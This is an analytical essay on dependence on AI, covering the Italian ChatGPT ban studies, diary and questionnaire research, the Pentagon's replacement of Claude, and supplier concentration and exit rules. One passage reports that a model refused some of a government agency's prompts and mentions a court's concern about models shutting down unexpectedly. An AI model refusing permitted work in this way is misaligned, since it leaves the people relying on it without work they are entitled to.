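People sometimes lose access to AI without a researcher arranging it. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service returned late that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the effect on more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain.

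Experienced developers' overall output didn't change. In the first two working days of the ban, less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day, and the quality of their work rose. Over a slightly longer period the effect shrank, and experienced developers closed fewer reported problems, perhaps because they had used ChatGPT for debugging. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the ChatGPT of early 2023 had been slowing beginners down with faulty code.

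Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached a conflicting conclusion about the same ban. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after. Losing ChatGPT reduced developers' output by 6.4%. ChatGPT had increased beginners' output the most. Developers' use of new programming languages, which the researchers treat as a sign of learning, fell by 8.4%.

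Bonabi and colleagues think a window of a few days is too short, because software goes through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing. The two teams also defined output differently and chose different comparison countries. School holidays may also have made young Italian programmers look unusually busy. The first two working days of the ban were the Monday and Tuesday before Easter, when schools in Austria and much of Spain were on holiday but Italian schools were still open. But Kreitmeir and Raschky examined GitHub activities that don't involve ChatGPT and concluded that seasonal factors were unlikely to explain their result.

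The longer study is probably the better guide to how useful ChatGPT was. Neither study reveals much about long-term dependence, since ChatGPT had been public for only four months when the ban began. Italian programmers could go back to working as they had the previous autumn, and employers had hardly had time to stop training beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found tentative signs that Italians got round the ban by using virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, though Bonabi and colleagues argue that this made little difference to their estimates.

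### Four days without language models

By 2026, researchers could study people who had built their working habits around AI. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the research team asked frequent users in South Korea to give up language models for four working days and write in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. They analysed data from ten people: six university students, a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher.

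All the participants found working without AI uncomfortable. They underestimated how long tasks would take, postponed some tasks and accepted lower standards in others. One graduate student stopped trying to write perfect English to a professor. Several were reluctant to ask colleagues for help because they worried about seeming lazy, although some who did ask found people more helpful than the AI. Participants also understood their work better when they did it themselves, and felt it was more their own.

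Oh and colleagues interpret the difficulties as signs that people had adapted their routines to AI, not that their skills had declined. But all the participants said that using language models had held back their skills, and the junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". The diaries can't show whether the participants' skills had declined, because nobody tested their unaided work.

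The study may also have missed the cases where going without ChatGPT would be hardest. One undergraduate said she wouldn't have taken part in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. She may never have learned to code, and a study that people can schedule around their deadlines won't show what happens when they need a skill they never learned.

A short interruption can make dependence look milder than it is because people can wait. One participant put tasks off until the four-day study was over, which would not work for four months. The benefits office in the earlier example can do a quarter of its normal work by hand, and its claimants can tolerate ten working days of delay. The office would seem to cope with a four-day outage because later claims would be delayed by only three days. Delays would exceed the ten-day limit only if the outage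 lasted more than 13 working days.

A short interruption can also make dependence look worse than it is. The first days are likely to be the hardest, before people have found their old notes, remembered how to search the web or worked out which colleague to ask. Researchers could separate these effects by continuing the interruption until the postponed work falls due and recording the amount and quality of work people finish each day. If output recovers, the early trouble was mostly adjustment, but if it stays low while the backlog grows, the participants had no workable exit option.

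### What dependence questionnaires measure

Researchers have begun to measure dependence on language models with questionnaires designed for the purpose. Oh and colleagues mention two from 2025, the LLM Dependence Scale and the LLM-D12, which separates instrumental dependence (needing the model to get things done) from relational dependence (treating it as a companion). Oh and colleagues used the instrumental part, scored from 6 to 36, to choose their ten participants. The four who used language models more than 20 times a day scored 21.5 on average, while the two who used them six to ten times a day averaged 25.5. Such a small, hand-picked sample can't establish a pattern, but the scores illustrate that frequent use and felt dependence are different things.

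Other questionnaires borrow from research on addiction. De Souza Santos and colleagues asked 119 software practitioners in 17 countries questions such as how often they had felt restless without a language model, become irritable when one was unavailable, or tried and failed to use one less. On most of the ten addiction-related questions, more than half answered "often" or "very often".

The respondents described their work in much less alarming terms. When asked to imagine finding one day that no language models were available, 45 people said they would be slower or less efficient, and 35 expected little or no effect. Only a few used emotional words such as "tedious" and "annoying". De Souza Santos and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of addiction. They don't present their questions as a validated scale. Every frequency question was worded so that "often" meant more of the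 behaviour, which would make people who tend to choose high answers seem more dependent.

Milton and colleagues found roughly the reverse among young Americans. Some called themselves dependent, although the group didn't score as dependent on existing scales. Questions about addiction can therefore suggest a problem that people don't report, or miss one that they do.

Survey questions about irritability and failed attempts to cut back do not reliably distinguish ordinary dependence from disempowering dependence. If researchers asked how often people had become irritable during a power cut, or had tried and failed to use less electricity, many would score highly even though their dependence is ordinary. A radiologist who disliked the hospital's diagnostic software and never thought about it at home would score close to zero, even if nobody in the department could still read a scan without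 it.

A questionnaire about disempowering dependence would ask different things:

- When did you last find a mistake in the AI's work, and how did you notice it?
- When did you last object to something it produced, and did anyone change it?
- What would you use if it disappeared tomorrow, and when did you last try that?

Most participants in De Souza Santos and colleagues' study wouldn't put AI-written code into a live product without human review. This suggests that they still value checking, though not that they would catch the errors. The study's question about a day without AI bears on whether participants could replace it, but some answers are ambiguous. One person said a day without AI wouldn't matter much because they would wait for the model to come back, which is sensible for an afternoon but doesn't give them another way to do the work.

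People can also misjudge their own abilities. Doctors may fear losing skills that are as good as ever, or feel confident when they have started to miss adenomas. Answers to the questions above would be more useful alongside records of errors caught, objections upheld and backups tested.

### Matching the evidence to the criteria

The usage records and the survey of software practitioners seem to disagree. Sharma and colleagues found serious reliance in about 1 in 390 conversations, while more than half of the practitioners reported frequent restlessness without AI. Much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. The rating guide for Claude excludes most technical use, which is what the practitioners were describing. Usage records can also miss distress about losing a chatbot, because people are most likely to feel it while the chatbot is unavailable and they can't tell it so.

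The field evidence bears on the criteria very unevenly:

| Source | Criterion | What would strengthen the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Retained expertise while AI is in use | Centres that get the software later, for comparison |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Retained expertise after AI | Tests of unaided work during the AI phase |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Breadth of delegation, mainly in personal life | Linked conversations and tests without AI |
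| Kreitmeir and Raschky; Bonabi and colleagues | Exit option after a few months of use | A similar interruption after years of use |
| Oh and colleagues | Exit option and recovery time | A longer break that includes unavoidable deadlines |
| De Souza Santos and colleagues | Checkability and exit option, as users see them | Planted errors and a rehearsed day without AI |

The colonoscopy studies provide the most direct evidence because they measured what doctors found rather than how dependent they felt. But they concern only one skill, and a doctor who finds fewer polyps without the software might still be good at rejecting its false alarms. The diary study covers a wider range of work but doesn't measure how well anyone did it.

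None of these studies tests whether people can effectively contest decisions made with AI, although many organisations already hold records that would help to measure this. A hospital could find out how often its doctors overrule the software and how often later results prove them right. A benefits office could check whether appeals corrected a smaller share of its wrong decisions after it adopted AI. If so, claimants would have lost some of their power to object, even if every caseworker felt able to work without the system.

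## Replacing an AI provider: the Pentagon's move off Claude, concentration and exit rules

Most studies of work without AI cover a few people for a few days. A much larger case began in 2026, when the US Department of Defense ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Anthropic's Claude. By September it had moved most of its classified AI work to other companies' models. The episode tests whether a large institution can switch AI suppliers, but not whether it can stop using AI.

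### A quarrel over two uses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. For a time Anthropic was the only AI vendor cleared for classified military use, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

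The department argued that a vendor inserts itself into the chain of command when it restricts lawful uses of a critical tool (quoted in Fortune, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive answered that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values and that current models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the department could choose another contractor and offered to help with the handover.

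Officials gave mixed signals about how much they needed Claude. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which a buyer with good alternatives would hardly need to do. Another official had already conceded that rival companies "are just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The officials made these remarks during a negotiation, so they are weak evidence of how dependent the department was.

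On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave the department six months to phase Claude out.

### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different conclusions about the penalties. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. On 25 September, in a separate case under another statute, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

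The California court found that Anthropic could do very little to a customer who already had the model, which is the issue that matters for dependence. The limits on use existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically, see how the department used Claude, or access the models once the department had installed them. The majority in Washington was more worried, citing the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

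A model can refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening, because its developer may have trained it to do so. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some of its prompts, and Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem. A buyer can check for such refusals before relying on a model, though it may not think of every request it will need to make in a war. Whether the supplier will sell it the next version can't be tested in advance, and that risk lasts longer because the best model changes every few months.

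### Seven months to leave

The deadline moved twice. Six months from Hegseth's announcement would have been 27 August. On 6 March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, set a limit of 180 days, which pushed the date to 2 September. Her nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traced these dates.

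Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He spoke 195 days after the order, two weeks past the original six months.

People who worked with Claude had expected a hard time. Staff and contractors described some of the difficulties in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026):

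- Replacement systems needed security certification, which the head of one contractor said could take 12 to 18 months.
- Developers would lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data.
- Some staff had gone back to querying data by hand in Microsoft Excel.

Customisation was another obstacle. An official cited in Defense One's *Pentagon’s war on Anthropic based on ‘dubious’ legal thinking and ideology* (2026) said that the military had spent hundreds of hours training the model. A command that had put more of its combat data into Claude than into ChatGPT would get better results from Claude, whichever model was better to begin with. Customers who customise a model in this way make it harder for themselves to switch, even if the supplier does nothing to keep them.

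The missed deadline is a poor measure of these difficulties, because much of the delay had other causes. The Air Force didn't issue its own order until 21 May, seven weeks after Davies's second memo. Some staff moved slowly because they expected the two sides to settle. The warning about certification also seems to have been too pessimistic for most of the work, unless the department shortened the process or ran old and new systems under temporary approvals.

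Exemptions would be a better measure, because a list of those Davies granted would show where the department couldn't replace Claude in time. She allowed them only for critical national-security work "where no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). CBS News reports that the systems affected included those for nuclear weapons and missile defence.

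Staff could keep using Claude throughout the phase-out. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei promised to supply it at nominal cost, with engineers to help. So the department never had to cope with losing Claude suddenly. A bank whose supplier went bankrupt might have only days to do what took the department about seven months.

### The conflicting reports about Maven

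Accounts differ most about the Maven Smart System, a platform for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. In March, Air Force Times reported that Maven contained prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, and that its owner, Palantir, would have to rebuild parts of it. In September, Michael said that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". But in late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement, and that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems.

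The two news reports that Toh and Mullins link to for this struggle date from March, and Palantir could have finished the work over the spring and summer, so the reports don't contradict Michael's account. But Michael was defending the department's decision, and even if Maven runs on a new model, it might not run as well. He said that users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. An IT contractor had complained in March that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither remark comes from a test, but the department could run one by giving analysts old cases with known outcomes and comparing their mistakes with each model.

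Even a flawless conversion would have replaced only one part of Maven. Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers funded its development. The department changed the model inside Maven, but it would probably find Palantir much harder to replace.

### A new supplier and the same need for AI

The department moved its work to other AI models. By the end of August, Grok and ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on its general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of what happened with Anthropic, because any one supplier might fall behind. That is a good reason to have several suppliers, and the department now depends less on each of them than it did on Anthropic.

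The department may be more dependent on AI as a whole. One official described telling staff to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another said that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That official blamed missing features, such as agents and inbox access, so the remark is little evidence of which model is better, but it suggests how much work some staff now expect to give to AI. The department escaped one company's monopoly, but it may be helping to build what Illich called a radical monopoly.

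The spreadsheets are the only sign in these accounts that anyone went back to working without a language model. Nobody reported whether the results were good enough or how long staff could have continued. The case therefore gives no evidence about whether the department could do without AI.

In June, Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security that tries to prevent a repeat. Agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly take on models from multiple vendors, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The first rule gives agencies more choice, but applying the second strictly could reduce it,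 because they might have to keep dropping good suppliers. OpenAI, for example, at first accepted the Pentagon's terms but added limits on surveillance after a backlash, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

Harsh treatment of one supplier could also frighten off others. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that seventeen former national-security officials warned that the ruling in Washington would threaten all defence contractors. So far the department hasn't run short of suppliers. Soon after the ban, generals were calling small AI companies that had struggled to get their attention, and large technology firms signed deals for classified work. The department also made an exception for quality. The National Security Agency was still using Anthropic's Claude Mythos in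 June, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026).

### What a small firm or a public office could do

Few customers could leave a provider on these terms. The department set its own deadline and extended it. It could order contractors to report where they used Claude, and its old supplier offered to help with the switch. In Emerson's terms, the department depended little on any one company because others wanted its business.

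A firm of twenty people has none of that influence, but it also has much less to move. It needs no military certification, and perhaps only four or five of its procedures rely on a particular model. The danger is that it could be forced to switch by a deadline it can't extend itself, for instance if the supplier closes its account or withdraws the model at a month's notice.

Public offices can lose a supplier because of a dispute they have no part in. After Trump's order, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles central purchasing for the US government, removed Anthropic from its AI platform and its main list of approved suppliers. Even offices that had no complaint about Claude and did no work involving weapons had to look for another supplier.

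The first useful precaution is to list which AI models an organization's software depends on. Breaking Defense points out that a customer may not know that an application uses Claude, because many software companies build on one another's products. A small office can't inspect its suppliers' code, but it can ask each supplier which models it uses and what it would do if one disappeared. The office can also keep its prompts, documents and a set of past cases with known answers outside the supplier's product. It could then test a second model on those cases in an afternoon and see what new kinds of mistakes it makes.

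Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has given cloud customers a right to switch providers, with no more than two months' notice and normally a 30-day transition. From January 2027 providers may not charge for switching. The act covers "data processing services", which should include most hosted language models. It makes it easier to take data out, but it doesn't help customers get a different model to respond to their old prompts in the same way, which may take most of the time.

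Several councils or clinics could also sign a joint contract that requires the supplier to keep an old model running for six months after announcing its withdrawal. A clinic negotiating alone is unlikely to get this term.

### Concentration in models, clouds and chips

A customer who changes models may still depend on the same cloud companies and chipmakers. Language models run on specialised chips in data centres, which cloud companies usually own. Anthropic is itself a customer of cloud companies. When Hegseth first announced the ban, it seemed to forbid any military contractor from doing business with Anthropic. One policy expert called that a death penalty for Claude, because Amazon and Google could no longer have hosted it. The department later narrowed the ban to work on defence contracts.

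Published figures measure these layers in different ways, so they are hard to compare. In 2024, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked 118 financial firms in Britain who supplied their AI. The three most-named model providers received 44% of all mentions of model providers, while the three most-named cloud providers received 73% of all mentions of cloud providers. These shares don't measure spending or work done, but they suggest that firms had more variety in model providers than in cloud providers.

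Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found a similar concentration in cloud services generally. In July 2025 it concluded that Amazon and Microsoft each took 30 to 40% of British customers' spending on basic cloud computing, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched each year. The authority thought that technical barriers and fees for moving data out discouraged switching, though low switching can also mean that customers are satisfied.

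Chips are even more concentrated. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google's and Amazon's own designs supplying much of the rest. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures chips for all three. If its factories stopped tomorrow, prices would rise and new capacity would run out, but the chips already in data centres would keep working. A benefits office would still have its AI the following week, whereas it might lose access if its cloud provider failed.

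There is good evidence against permanent lock-in, at least for models. The department moved about 90% of its classified AI work in under seven months. It has also asked cloud companies to make their systems easier to connect, to avoid depending on one of them, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). Anyone can also download and keep an open-weight model. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average.

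A lag of a few months hardly matters to an office that sorts letters, but it could matter a lot in cybersecurity, because a newer model may find a flaw that an older one misses. The government is interested in Mythos largely because of its ability to find flaws. An open-weight model also needs computers to run on, and a hospital that rents them can lose access to them even though it keeps its downloaded model.

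### When several suppliers fail together

On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, prevented programs from finding one of its databases. American users filed more than 315,000 reports of problems with AWS on the website Downdetector, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. The AI search company Perplexity and services at Lloyds Bank and Britain's tax authority all went down because they were built on AWS. Nine days later a failure in Microsoft's cloud led to nearly 96,000 reports.

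A simple calculation shows how much a shared cloud weakens a backup. Let *s* be the share of the time that the cloud is down, and *p* the share of the time that each AI provider is down through a fault of its own. If those separate faults are independent, a customer of two providers has no AI for a share of the time equal to

*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*²

Suppose each provider is unavailable about 1% of the time in total, and that half of this comes from the cloud. With 8,760 hours in a year, the results are:

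| Arrangement | Hours a year without AI |
|---|---|
| One provider | About 88 |
| Two providers with nothing in common | Just under 1 |
| Two providers on the same cloud | About 44 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. A second provider prevents nearly all the downtime caused by separate faults but none of the downtime caused by shared ones. A third provider on the same cloud would save the customer only minutes.

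How often faults are shared is therefore an important number, and the outage records give some comfort. Downdetector's data, which ICTbusiness took from the analytics company Ookla, contain 51 days of serious disruption to four leading AI services in the first three months of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of them and ChatGPT for two. Most of the trouble was evidently peculiar to one service, so a customer with access to both would often have had a working model. (The count exaggerates how unreliable Claude was compared with ChatGPT. A serious day meant ten times a service's own usual number of reports, and a service that is growing fast passes that mark more easily.)

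Providers can also fail together without sharing a cloud. If a popular service goes down during working hours, its users may switch to a rival and overload it.

### What regulators count as dangerous dependence

Financial regulators have thought about dependence on suppliers for longer than most, because one supplier's failure could stop payments at hundreds of banks. In December 2023, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that advises governments but can't bind them, published tools for managing such suppliers. It describes a dependency as systemic if the relevant authority judges that the supplier's failure could affect financial stability. So a contract that is harmless when held by one small insurer might be dangerous if fifty banks had it.

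The board has since applied this approach to AI. In November 2024 it listed reliance on a few AI suppliers among the main ways AI could make the financial system less stable. It also listed the risk that many firms using the same models might all buy or sell at once. In October 2025 it published a follow-up report on monitoring, which treats generative AI as a supply chain running from chips through cloud services to models. The board found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring and lacked comparable data. For example, a regulator may know which cloud a bank uses without knowing which language model the bank's fraud software uses.

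The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, does have legal force. It has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It covers digital services generally, so a language model that a bank buys as a hosted service falls under it. European authorities decide which suppliers are "critical" to the financial system by considering:

- how badly a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services;
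- how important the firms that rely on it are;
- how far those firms' critical functions depend on it, including through subcontractors;
- how hard it would be to replace.

The act gives two reasons why a supplier might be hard to replace. There may be no real alternative, even a partial one, or moving the data and the work may cost too much, take too long or create too much risk. The Pentagon's test for exemptions, that "no viable alternative exists", covers only the first reason. Claude was hard to replace for the second reason, even though several rivals were willing to take over.

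In November 2025 the European authorities published their first list of critical suppliers, which they now oversee directly. The 19 suppliers include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Leaving those two out made sense if banks mostly reached the models through those clouds, but the authorities won't learn from overseeing a cloud business whether a developer is about to withdraw a model.

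### What DORA requires before an exit

Individual firms must also consider, before signing a contract for an important function, whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether they already rely heavily on it. They must keep a register of their digital suppliers. For every service that supports a critical or important function, they need an exit plan that would let them leave without disrupting their business or harming their clients. They must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The contract must also require the supplier to keep providing the service through an adequate transition period.

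If such rules had applied to the Pentagon, they would have helped with some of its problems. A good register would have shown where Claude was in use, so contractors wouldn't have had to search for it over the summer. A tested plan would probably have included a second model already certified for classified networks. Parts of the move would still have been difficult, since a customised model can't be retrained in advance, but much of the seven months went on work that an organisation can do before it has a reason to leave.

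DORA's rules on suppliers mainly concern what happens when a supplier fails. That risk overlaps only partly with disempowering dependence. A bank could have a sound exit plan for its lending model and still have nobody who notices the model turning down good applicants.

### Does any rule require people who can do the work?

DORA requires a firm to identify alternatives and to have a plan that allows it to move the service to another supplier or bring it back in-house. An open-weight model on the firm's own computers could count as in-house. The rule doesn't require the firm to employ people who could do the work without AI, so a bank could comply by replacing one language model with another on a different cloud, even if none of its employees remembered how to assess a loan.

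The European Banking Authority's 2019 outsourcing guidelines come closer. They require that a bank not become an "empty shell" and that it keep enough competent staff to oversee the work it outsources. The EU's AI Act likewise requires competent overseers for high-risk systems. But someone competent to oversee a system that rejects 200 applications a day may be unable to decide 200 applications themselves, or even to find out how many colleagues still could.

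In aviation, American rules go further and require airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including a departure and an arrival on instruments. An airline can't meet this requirement by buying a second autopilot. Regulators accepted the cost because the autopilot may disconnect in mid-flight, when there is no time to change suppliers.

Applying this rule to every use of AI would be wasteful. An office that uses AI to summarise meetings can wait for the service to come back, so it doesn't need stand-by minute-takers. The case for the rule is strongest where people can't wait for a change of supplier, as with benefit payments or emergency care. A regulator could require organisations that provide these services to switch their AI off for a day each year and report the results. To limit any harm to patients or claimants, the organisations could start by testing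 a tenth of their cases, which would at least show whether the rest were at risk.
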